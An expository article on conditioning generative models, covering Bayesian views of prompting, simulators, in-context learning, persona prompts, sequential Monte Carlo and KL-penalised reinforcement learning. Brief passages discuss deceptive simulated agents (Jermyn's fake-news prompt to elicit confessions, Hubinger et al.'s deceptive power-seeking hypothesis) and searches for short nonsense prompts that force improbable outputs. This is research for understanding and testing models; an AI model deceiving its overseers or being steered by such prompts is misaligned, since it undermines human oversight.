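# Conditioning generative models on prompts and latents, and how they interpret out-of-distribution conditions

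## What it means to condition a generative model

A generative model learns from examples a probability distribution p(x) over data such as text, images, speech or robot movements, and produces new data by sampling from it. Without a condition, a model of web text produces a more or less arbitrary web page. Users want something more specific, so they condition the model by fixing a requirement c and sampling from p(x | c), the distribution of outputs given c. The most familiar example is typing a question into a chatbot, where the question is the condition.

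The theory of conditioning a generative model is short and old. Most of the difficulty comes from conditions unlike anything in the training data, where the definitions no longer determine an answer but a neural network still produces one.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models assemble p(x) from small pieces. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of the whole text is then a product:

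p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, so a program that can predict the next token implicitly assigns a probability to every possible text. Older n-gram models estimated these factors by counting short word sequences. A large language model estimates them with a neural network that learns to predict the next word, as Vassar College's lecture slides *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) explain.

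To generate text, the network takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. After "The capital of France is", the network might assign a probability of 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the rest over other tokens, such as "a", "the" and "located", so most runs would continue with "Paris".

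Training uses a penalty called the log loss. At each position in a real text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the total penalty.

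The training distribution is the distribution from which the training data came, and its support is the set of things to which it gives a probability above zero. The model has its own distribution. The usual last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so no string is strictly impossible for the model. Researchers call a condition out-of-distribution when it is absent from the training data or extremely rare there, regardless of the probability the model gives it.

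### Conditional probability

The conditional distribution p(x|c) gives the probabilities of outputs once c holds. Its definition is a ratio:

p(x|c) = p(x, c) / p(c)

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 letters. A hundred open with "Dear Sir", 150 are complaints, and 60 are both. A letter picked at random is a complaint with probability 0.15. A letter that opens with "Dear Sir" is a complaint with probability 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6. Bayes' rule reaches the same number from the other side:

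p(x|c) = p(c|x) · p(x) / p(c)

Complaints open with "Dear Sir" 40 per cent of the time, so Bayes' rule again gives 0.4 × 0.15 / 0.10 = 0.6. The rule lets us treat a condition as evidence. The opening raises the probability that a letter is a complaint because complaints use it more often than other letters do.

A language model can condition on a prompt (tokens placed at the start of the text) without extra work, because it already computes the probability of each token given everything before it. Other conditions are harder to meet, such as requiring a story to end with a particular sentence. A user could sample stories until one ends that way, but if only one in a million does, this takes about a million samples. Much of the engineering in this field consists of substitutes for this procedure that need less computation.

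The ratio also leaves p(x|c) undefined when the condition has zero probability. If no letter in the archive opens with "Greetings, Martian", then p(c) is zero, and computing the ratio would mean dividing by zero. A network trained on the archive will still continue a letter with that opening, but we can't use the ratio to judge whether the continuation is right.

### Three meanings of "latent"

A latent is a variable that affects the output but isn't part of the observed data. Writers on generative models use the word for at least three different things, and "conditioning on latents" means something different in each case.

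In the oldest sense a latent is a hidden fact about whatever produced the data. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips. For each sequence a program first picked the coin's bias τ at random between 0 and 1; the network saw the flips and never saw τ. The best possible prediction of the next flip averages over every bias the coin might have, weighting each by its probability given the flips so far:

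p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∫ p(xₙ | τ) · p(τ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) dτ

If all biases are equally likely before any flips, the integral equals (h + 1) / (n + 2) after h heads in n flips. Eight heads in ten flips give a prediction of 0.75, slightly below the observed rate of 0.8 because ten flips are weak evidence. A prompt here is a run of flips, and it changes the prediction by changing how probable each value of the hidden bias is.

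*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) applies the same idea to the world instead of coins. It treats a language model as a network of hidden states that represent people, places and events, plus a model of how those states end up as text on the internet and then in a training set. Conditioning on a text means inferring the states most likely to have produced it, including past states. For example, news that someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was there yesterday. But the user can condition only on what the data would show, which the paper calls an observation conditional, and not on what is actually true.

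In the second sense, a latent is a vector that a generator takes as input. Many image models have the form x = g(z), where g is the trained network and z is the latent code, usually drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution (*Controllable and Compositional Generation with Latent-Space Energy-Based Models*, 2021). The user controls the output by choosing z, or a distribution over z, without having to infer anything. *Generative Visual Prompt* (2022) chooses a distribution over z to steer image generators without retraining them, but it can only produce images that the generator already covers.

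Researchers who study the insides of networks often use "latent" in a third sense, to mean activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. Anthropic found a direction in activation space that tracks how far a model is acting as an AI assistant. Pushing the activations along such a direction changes the output, a technique called activation steering. An activation may well encode a hidden fact, which is a latent in the first sense, but researchers have to check this for each direction they find.

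The common methods of control line up with these senses as follows.

| Method | What the user fixes | Which latent it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The opening tokens | Hidden facts, by inference only |
| Learned label | An extra input that accompanied each training example, such as a topic or (in the Decision Transformer) a reward | Hidden facts, as far as the label tracked them in the data |
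| Latent code | The generator's input vector | The code itself, directly |
| Activation steering | A vector added inside the network | Activations, directly |
| Soft prompt | Input vectors that correspond to no token | Activations, through the input |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing at the time of use; further training changes the weights | None directly; on some accounts it shifts which hidden facts the model assumes |

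Soft prompts fit the scheme badly. They enter the model in the same place as an ordinary prompt, but Genewein and colleagues found that they put the network into internal states that no sequence of real tokens of the same length produces. It is therefore hard to justify calling them "evidence" in the Bayesian sense.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict the next token on a large body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a base model can serve as a crude assistant. The developer writes the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", inserts the user's request, and samples the Assistant's next line. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before this dialogue. The dialogue conditions the model, without changing its weights, so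 that helpful replies become the most probable continuation.

Developers then use post-training to adjust the weights, with example dialogues and rewards, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Hubinger and colleagues want the word "conditioning" to cover this too, at least when fine-tuning yields a conditional of the pre-trained distribution. Marks and colleagues similarly think that post-training mainly refines one of the many characters a base model can produce, but they are unsure how complete this account is. The mathematics of p(x|c) applies cleanly to a prompt, but its application to a model with altered weights is a hypothesis.

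### Simulators and simulacra

*Simulators*, an essay posted in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, did much to popularize the idea that a model is separate from the characters it produces. Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined future systems into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that language models such as OpenAI's GPT series were none of these.

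The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which determine how any arrangement of matter changes from one moment to the next. The laws have no aims, although they govern people who do, and a student's failure on an exam is not evidence of a flaw in the laws. Similarly, a trained network determines the probabilities of what comes next, given the text so far. janus calls the network in this role a simulator. A simulacrum is anything the simulator generates in the text, such as a character, a conversation or a thunderstorm. One story can contain several simulacra with opposed goals, and the network does not acquire those goals just by generating them.

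If a model fails a test under one prompt, it is first a failure of the character or document that the prompt produced, and the model may do better under another prompt. Prompt programming is the craft of finding that better prompt. The comparison with physics is loose, because a physical state contains everything needed to apply the laws, whereas a page of text leaves out nearly everything about the situation behind it, so the network has to treat the page as partial evidence.

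People disagree about how much the word "simulator" implies about the inside of a network. Bereska and Gavves (2023) take a strong view in *Taming Simulators*, claiming that a model trained to predict text will simulate the causal processes that produced the text if optimisation goes far enough. A critical review posted under janus's essay offered a good counterexample to any such general claim. Some web pages print a cryptographic hash (a code that is easy to compute from a string but hard to reverse) followed by the string itself. The writer started from the string, but the hash comes first on the page, so replaying the writer's steps in page order does not help to predict the text. Defenders replied that the simulation is the text as it grows token by token, and that janus says almost nothing in the essay about how the network computes each token.

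The weaker reading seems safer, and conditioning doesn't require a stronger one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that the network contains a model of the world, but they present this as one of several hypotheses, ranging from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. Marks and colleagues keep the network and the character separate in their account of 2026 assistants, and leave open whether all of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the character.

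### What the training objective aims at

janus described the target of predictive training as Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the training distribution. As a statement about the objective this is correct, and the proof takes one line. Let ξ be the training distribution and π the network's distribution. The network's average log loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by

E_ξ[−log π(x)] − E_ξ[−log ξ(x)] = D_KL(ξ ‖ π) ≥ 0

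The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right is zero only when π equals ξ. A network that reached zero would also match every conditional probability of the training distribution, including the weighted average over hidden coins.

Genewein and colleagues say that a trained network matches the Bayesian ideal provided that it can represent the target and training fully converges. For the largest models, they add that limited data and unfamiliar inputs could also make the Bayesian account fail, though they expect models to come closer to the ideal as they improve. They cite earlier experiments that found near-optimal prediction in small networks on artificial data, where the right answer is known exactly. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) reports that there has been little careful study of how such predictors behave when an experimenter controls the condition.

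A generative model can produce samples that look accurate individually and still get the distribution of hidden quantities behind them wrong, so small errors can matter more than you would expect from the loss. *When does Observational Data Teach Latent Dynamics?*, a 2026 paper from the ICLR machine-learning conference, studied hidden quantities that vary across training examples: the speed of a planned movement, the total energy of a simulated double pendulum, and the speaking rate of a synthetic voice. A perfect copy of the training distribution would reproduce the spread of these quantities. Real generators deviated from it in consistent ways, because slight errors in the output can correspond to large, systematic errors in the hidden quantity.

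Training uses a finite set of examples, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) gives the exact minimiser of the loss on such a set, which is a model that reproduces the frequencies in the sample. Such a model has only memorised the sample and makes no prediction for an opening the sample does not contain. Any sensible behaviour that real models show on new text comes from regularities that the architecture and training procedure happen to favour and that the loss does not specify. Contexts with zero probability under ξ contribute nothing to the average above, so two networks can have identical losses and disagree completely about how to continue "Greetings, Martian". janus raised the same worry, in terms borrowed from physics, that many different laws may fit the training data equally well and diverge outside it.

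### The two questions of 2022

In *Simulators*, under topics for later work, janus wrote that conditioning preserves properties of the distribution in ways that may be welcome or unwelcome, and that nobody knew how a powerful simulator would interpret out-of-distribution conditions. *Simulators* also suggested conditioning on latents instead of prompts, but left open which kind.

When each output either meets a condition or fails it, ideal conditioning sets the probability of the failing outputs to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor, 1/p(c), so an output that was twice as probable as another stays twice as probable. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jozdien describes this as a prior over worlds that returns those satisfying the condition, weighted by how likely they were to begin with. Everything that ordinarily accompanies the condition comes with it, including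 errors and bad habits. How closely a real network follows this rule under each method in the table is an empirical question.

The other question is what a model does when the condition has little or no precedent. Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) proposes exposing a deceptive simulated agent by prompting the model with invented news, for instance that DeepMind had perfected tools for reading an AI's internals and was offering a prize to deceptive models that confessed. The proposal assumes that the model remains a good model of the world whatever it is conditioned on, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this. Given such a prompt, a network might continue as though the news were true, treat the text as fiction, or produce something that fits neither reading.

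## Prompts as evidence about where a text comes from

A base model treats a prompt as the opening of a document and continues it the way documents with that opening usually continue. Experts, amateurs, journalists and novelists would continue it differently, so much of a prompt's effect comes from making some sources more probable than others.

A hypothetical archive of 1,000 medical documents illustrates the size of the effect. Experts wrote 100 of them, and 90 per cent of those are accurate. Amateurs wrote the other 900, and 50 per cent of those are accurate. Without a prompt, a model that reproduced the archive perfectly would write like an expert one time in ten, and 54 per cent of its documents would be accurate (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5).

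Now the user starts the document with the header of a medical journal. The header appears on 60 of the expert documents (60 per cent) and 18 of the amateur ones (2 per cent).

p(expert | header) = 60 / (60 + 18) ≈ 0.77

p(accurate | header) ≈ 0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81

The header raises accuracy from 54 to 81 per cent without changing the model's medical knowledge. (This calculation assumes that the header gives no information about accuracy beyond who the author is.) No header can raise accuracy above 90 per cent, because no source in the archive is more accurate than that. The header also becomes less useful as more amateurs use it. If 20 per cent of the amateurs copied it, the probability that an expert wrote a text with the header would be only 60 / 240, or 25 per cent, and accuracy would be 60 per cent.

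In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this example on real text. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens from the web, putting each document's web domain before its text for the first 90 per cent of training. They then gave the model CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with different domains before the questions. It scored 54.7 per cent with no domain, 60.9 per cent with factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent with the domain of the message board 4chan.

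Gao and colleagues made up a suitable domain for each of their ten test sets, such as factquizmaster.com, and these domains raised the average score of the model trained with headers from 56.7 to 57.2. A conventionally trained model's score rose only from 55.7 to 55.8, which is roughly what you would expect if a header is evidence only for a model that has seen headers and texts together. But the differences are small, and the researchers trained each model only once. A Wikipedia domain also made the conventional model's output less toxic, so that model had evidently learned some associations between domains and text too.

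Labeling a text's source may help training more than explicitly labeling its quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up pre-training, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference.

### Prompt programming

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, applied this way of thinking to writing prompts for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released as a base model in 2020. They advised looking for a prompt that a human writer would naturally continue with the output you want and with nothing else.

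The second half of the advice is harder to follow. Given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, GPT-3 often continues with another French sentence, since nothing in the text rules out a longer French passage. Adding a line break after the sentence helps, as does writing "this French sentence" in the instruction. Labeling the sentence "French:" and the next line "English:" works better still, because hardly any documents with that layout continue in French.

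Reynolds and McDonell describe several ways of writing such prompts. Direct specification names the task or sets up a layout that implies it, without explaining how to do it. Demonstration gives solved examples, which suits tasks with an unusual format. A proxy uses a character or familiar situation to stand for a set of requirements. For example, you could ask for Gandhi's answer to a moral question instead of listing your criteria, or write the prompt as a conversation between a teacher and a student to get patient explanations and corrections. Without the teacher and student, a request to point out every mistake may produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker is always wrong and the other gets increasingly exasperated.

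They also wrote metaprompts, which lead the model to write the rest of its own prompt. One example is the phrase "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which lets the model work through the problem before it answers. Another is a short story about a machine that finds the best-qualified expert, living or dead, for any question. When the question was how to make advanced AI safe, the model completed the story with Elon Musk as the expert. That is a plausible way for such a story to continue, but it is questionable whether Musk is the best-qualified person.

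Reynolds and McDonell tested French-to-English translation on two GPT-3 models, Babbage and the larger Curie. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. "Original format" is the layout from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which they reran. The last prompt includes the statement that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase.

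| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Original format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original format, 1 example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Original format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French: / English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French: / English:", 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French: / English:", 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, a prompt format with just two language names and two colons scored higher than the original format with ten worked examples. Adding ten examples to the colon format raised its score by only 0.1 points. Ten sentences are too few to teach a model French, and Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mostly help the model locate a task it has already learned. A single example lowered the colon format's score, and the outputs suggested that GPT-3 was treating the example as an earlier part of the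 same story.

These results cover one task on two models, and they don't show that examples are useless. OpenAI had reported BLEU scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, on what were probably the same two models. Those scores are better than any in the table, but Reynolds and McDonell couldn't rerun that test. They suspected that much of the remaining gap came from cases where GPT-3 never attempted a translation, which an average BLEU score doesn't distinguish from bad translations.

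### In-context learning as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea of locating a task a mathematical form. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Suppose that every training document has a hidden concept θ, such as "short biography", which governs how its tokens follow one another. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt of examples, the same inference yields

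p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt) dθ

This is the same calculation as for the coin with a hidden bias, with the concept in place of the bias. If the examples make one concept far more probable than all the others, the model in effect selects it.

The difficulty is that prompts do not look like training documents. A biography moves from name to nationality to occupation. A prompt of the form "Albert Einstein was German / Mahatma Gandhi was Indian / Marie Curie was" jumps from a nationality to a new name, which biographies seldom do. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway. Let θ* be the concept behind the examples and θ any rival. The rival's weight relative to θ* after n examples is proportional to exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the two. If this average settles below zero, the rival's weight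 shrinks exponentially. A sufficient condition is

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, over the tokens of one example, how strongly each token is expected to favour θ* over θ. The right side bounds how much the unnatural joins between examples can reduce that evidence. Suppose each example favours θ* by a factor of eight and each join reduces this by at most a factor of four. Each example then favours θ* by at least a factor of two overall, so ten examples favour it by at least a factor of 1,024. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

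The proof needs strong assumptions. Each concept must be a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states with fixed probabilities and emits a token from each. The network must match the training distribution exactly. The separator between examples must not strongly favour any concept, the prompt must have non-zero probability under the right concept, and that concept must appear in the training data.

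Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five such concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones, but not when the training data had only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from it. Two of the results resemble GPT-3's behaviour but don't fit a simple account of inference. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although inference that treats the examples as independent would not depend on their order. In some settings, adding a first example also made the predictions worse, much as it did in the colon layout.

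The theory assumes a perfect fit, so it also doesn't predict differences between networks. A 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer had the same loss on held-out text, but the 16-layer one was right 85 per cent of the time and the 12-layer one 81 per cent.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later analysis that drops the restrictive assumptions and, for a mixture of N components, bounds the error from the context by log(N)/τ, where τ is the context length. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites non-Bayesian explanations, which treat in-context learning as kernel regression (predicting by averaging the answers to similar examples) or as gradient descent inside the network. These accounts may be compatible with the Bayesian one, because a network could use either procedure to approximate Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual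 Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian model to cover activation steering as well as prompts.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

If prompts are evidence, it is natural to ask what a given prompt implies. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked instead whether there is any prompt at all that produces a given output. They borrowed the question from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how an input can steer a system such as an aircraft. Take a fixed text x₀ and allow up to k tokens in front of it. The reachable set is

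R^k(x₀) = { y : some prompt u of at most k tokens makes the model output y after u + x₀ }

where the model always outputs its most probable token. For 5,000 passages from Wikipedia, an automatic search looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token come next. It found one for the token that really came next in at least 97 per cent of cases, across three models of 7 to 40 billion parameters. For the 75 tokens that a model already ranked highest, it succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time.

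The results were more surprising for targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from the most to the least probable token. On Falcon-7b the search found working prompts for 46 per cent of them, and the length of prompt needed was almost unrelated to how improbable the target had been. Four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to make one of the least probable tokens the most probable. These percentages are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. The tests also cover only a single output token, and steering a whole paragraph could be much harder.

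Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction, for one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens. Call the part of the layer's output that points away from the target Y⊥. If, at any position i, the fixed text alone produces

‖Y⊥,ᵢ‖ > k · γᵢ

then no prompt of k tokens can bring the output to the target. The factor γᵢ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the token vectors. The bound rises in proportion to k, so longer prompts rule out less. It applies to one layer and not to a complete model.

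The two accounts explain different things, and I don't expect either to replace the other. The search could use meaningless strings, and it is hard to see what four such tokens could reveal about an author that would justify so large a change. They are better understood as inputs for which training did little to constrain the network's behaviour. The evidence account is the more useful guide for writing ordinary prompts, but a low probability under ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee that a model will never produce a certain output.

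### What the camera shows

Even a model that infers perfectly from its prompt predicts only what will be observed, which may not show what is happening. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this limit with a system that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If it predicts a picture of a diamond, the diamond may be safe, or a thief may have put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and the prediction is accurate in either case.

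A language model's "camera" is the process that collected its training data. A prompt is called an observation conditional because it can fix only what this process could have recorded. For example, a prompt can condition directly on a report that claims to solve a problem, but it can condition on the solution being right only by describing observations that would make that likely.

They tried this with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, always taking the most probable token. The first prompt was only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The model wrote that, unfortunately, there is no single solution. That is a sensible prediction, since a paper with that title would be unlikely to contain one. The second prompt put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the same title, where ARC stands for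 the Alignment Research Center. The model then wrote an introduction announcing that the report presents a full solution and outlines a set of principles and strategies.

The extra words made the model more likely to produce a serious attempt, or at least a document that claims to be one. This doesn't show whether the text is the best solution the model could give. Hubinger and colleagues add that both outputs were first attempts and that text-davinci-003 had been fine-tuned, which makes it harder to interpret as a pure predictor. The base version of GPT-3 tended to repeat itself under the same settings, though it also seemed to predict no real solution when given only the title.

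More observations can narrow the gap between a claim and the truth. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on detailed reviews of the report, news coverage from reliable outlets, signed endorsements by researchers, and the page not having gone up on April Fools' Day. Labels for source and date in the training data would also help, including with the separate problem of asking for documents from the future. But people can forge or mislabel any of these observations. As a small example, Gao and colleagues invented the domain factquizmaster.com, and it still improved the answers.

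A model's inferences also depend on what else it has learned. One of their examples is a prompt stating that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about him might infer that he went home to his family, while one that has learned he grew up there might infer that there was an earthquake.

### Do expert roles improve accuracy?

Many people start their prompts with something like "You are an experienced cardiologist". This should make the answers more accurate if it works like the journal header, but its record is poor. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. In 2025, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested for robustness and fidelity to the role as well as an advantage from expertise.

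Hu and colleagues tested expert roles on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a role, 68.0 per cent with a very short expert description and 66.3 per cent with a long one. On open-ended questions, expert roles improved writing, information extraction and some other categories, but made coding and mathematics worse.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields to GPT-4o mini. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them. A generic expert role barely changed accuracy (4.052, against 4.054 without a role), but it raised depth of expertise from 3.638 to 3.823 and lowered clarity from 4.896 to 4.716. When a search step matched the role to each question, answers were deeper still, but less clear and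 slightly less accurate. These matched roles did best on requests for advice, while a prompt with no role did best on requests to explain a concept.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and prepared each task with and without it. A judge model rated the answers as more factually correct with the role for seven of eight models, by 0.5 to 9 percentage points. For the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rating fell by 4.6 points. The judge worked from a checklist and didn't look anything up, so it could have passed a confidently stated error. I put more weight on the MMLU results because MMLU has an answer key, although Hu and colleagues tested smaller, older models.

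Ji and colleagues also gave each task rules that a program can check exactly, such as a word limit, a fixed closing phrase or a ban on commas. Compliance with these rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models when the prompt included a role.

### From evidence to instruction

All three studies used post-trained models, and post-training changes how a prompt affects the output. A base model may continue "Translate French to English:" with more French, because some documents continue that way. After post-training on dialogues in which an assistant carries out requests, the model almost always responds with a translation. The output still depends on the prompt, but it now follows the pattern of an assistant responding to a request rather than that of documents with the same opening.

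A role then becomes an instruction about how to answer. The model writes at greater length, with more technical terms and more caveats, which fits what Xiao and colleagues found. Consistent with this, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* that small instruction-tuned models judged the relationship between the same two sentences differently depending on whether the prompt stressed agreement, contradiction or uncertainty.

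Hu and colleagues suggest that a role in the prompt triggers instruction-following at the expense of recalling facts. Roles lowered MMLU scores most in the models that developers had tuned most heavily to follow such prompts, which supports the idea but doesn't prove it. Some of their other results are hard to explain if a role is evidence about an author. In models trained on a stronger reasoning model's worked solutions, every role, whatever its subject, improved scores in reasoning, coding and science, which dominated the training data. The drop in compliance that Ji and colleagues measured also makes sense if the role is one more instruction competing with the rest.

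The gains may be missing because post-training has already made expert-like answers the default. In the archive example, if experts wrote 95 per cent of the documents to begin with, adding the journal header would raise the probability of an expert author to 99.8 per cent, but accuracy only from 88 to 90 per cent. Real experts also rarely open a text by announcing that they are experts, so the usual phrase would be weaker evidence than a journal header even for a base model. Neither point explains why accuracy on MMLU went down. Separating these explanations would require testing the same roles and headers on a base model and on the assistant made from it, which none of the three studies did.

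## Conditions that a prompt cannot state

A prompt fixes particular tokens at known positions, but many useful conditions concern the whole output. Adam Jermyn's examples include text that people would rate as positive and text that never involves violence, neither of which is equivalent to any list of fixed tokens.

A user can of course write "This story contains no violence" at the top and let the model continue. The model then samples from the texts that tend to follow that sentence, which are not the same as the texts without violence. Call the sentence u and the condition c. By Bayes' rule,

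p(x | u) ∝ p(u | x) · p(x)

p(x | c) ∝ 1[x meets c] · p(x)

where the bracket is 1 if the text meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The two distributions agree only if authors put the sentence in front of non-violent stories at a constant rate and never in front of violent ones.

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 stories, and 700 of them have no violence. Of those 700, 100 are for children. A sentence saying that the story has no violence appears on 30 of the children's stories, 5 other non-violent stories and 5 violent parodies. If c is the absence of violence, sampling from p(x|c) would give no violent stories and 14 per cent children's stories. Continuing from the sentence would give 12.5 per cent violent stories and 75 per cent children's stories. A post-trained assistant would treat the sentence as an instruction and probably obey it more often, but its stories could still differ from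 samples from p(x|c) in other ways, such as being blander.

### Sampling until the condition holds

Rejection sampling, the simplest exact method, discards outputs until one meets the condition. Accepted outputs follow p(x|c) exactly if the checker is right. This takes 1/p(c) samples on average, so a condition that holds for one output in a thousand takes an average of 1,000 samples. There is still a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 samples meets the condition.

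A method that takes less compute applies the check before every token. For example, a code generator can remove every token that would break the programming language's grammar. This usually makes the output grammatical at the first attempt, but it distorts the distribution.

Suppose an output has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second token meets the condition with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The acceptable outputs that start with A therefore have a total probability of 0.009, and those that start with B have 0.09, so B should come first in 91 per cent of cases. But the program doesn't remove A, because A can still lead to an acceptable output, so 90 per cent of the outputs start with A.

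*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed a way to sample from an approximation of the right distribution as the text is generated. The program keeps several unfinished texts, called particles, each with a weight that starts at 1. It then repeats three steps.

1. Extend: add a token to each particle, sampled from the tokens that the fast check allows.
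2. Reweight: multiply each particle's weight by the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens. If there is also a slower check, such as running the code written so far, multiply by the ratio of its new score to its old one.
3. Resample: draw a new set of particles from the current set, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and give them all equal weight. Particles with low weights tend to disappear, and those with high weights get copied.

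In symbols, the second step is

w_t = w_{t−1} · L(x_{<t}) · Φ(x_{≤t}) / Φ(x_{<t})

where L is the probability of the allowed tokens and Φ is the score from the slower check.

With ten particles in the two-token example, about nine would start with A and one with B. After the second token, each A particle has a weight of 0.01 and the B particle has a weight of 0.9. B's share is 0.9 / 0.99, or 91 per cent, which is the correct value. In a longer text, resampling would replace most of the A particles with copies of the B particle, and the program would use its remaining computation to continue those copies.

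Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, tested a version of this with ten particles. They used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, except on the data-science task, where they used one with 70 billion. The scores below are accuracies, except for the molecules, where the score comes from a standard formula for how closely a molecule resembles a drug.

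| Task | Model alone | Grammar check at each token | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal formally | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Designing molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Data-science code | 0.21 | not used | 0.41 |
| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Some of this improvement comes from extra information. In the planning task, the slower check simulated a plan already known to be correct, which the model alone was not given. Loula and colleagues found that correcting the weights contributed only modestly compared with the slower checks and resampling. But on a representative problem from each task, the corrected methods came closer to the target distribution, as the theory predicts.

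Resampling helps only if an unfinished text gives some sign of whether it will succeed. A story may be peaceful until a murder in the last sentence, and by then the program has already used its computation on the wrong particle.

### Training with a reward

Rejection sampling and sequential Monte Carlo repeat their extra computation for every output. A developer who always wants the same condition can instead use reinforcement learning to change the model's weights once. A program or a second model gives each output x a reward r(x), and training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable.

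Maximising only the average reward would ruin the model as a generator. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimal model would produce the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If several texts tied for the highest score, any mixture of them would be optimal, so the objective would not preserve their original proportions.

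Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p be the original distribution and q the new one. Training then aims to maximise

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · D_KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets the price of each unit of divergence. To find the best q, write out the divergence and put everything under one average:

J(q) = −β · E_q[log q(x) − log p(x) − r(x)/β]

Now define a new distribution

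p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting log p*(x) + log Z for log p(x) + r(x)/β gives

J(q) = β · log Z − β · D_KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals p*. The optimum is therefore p*.

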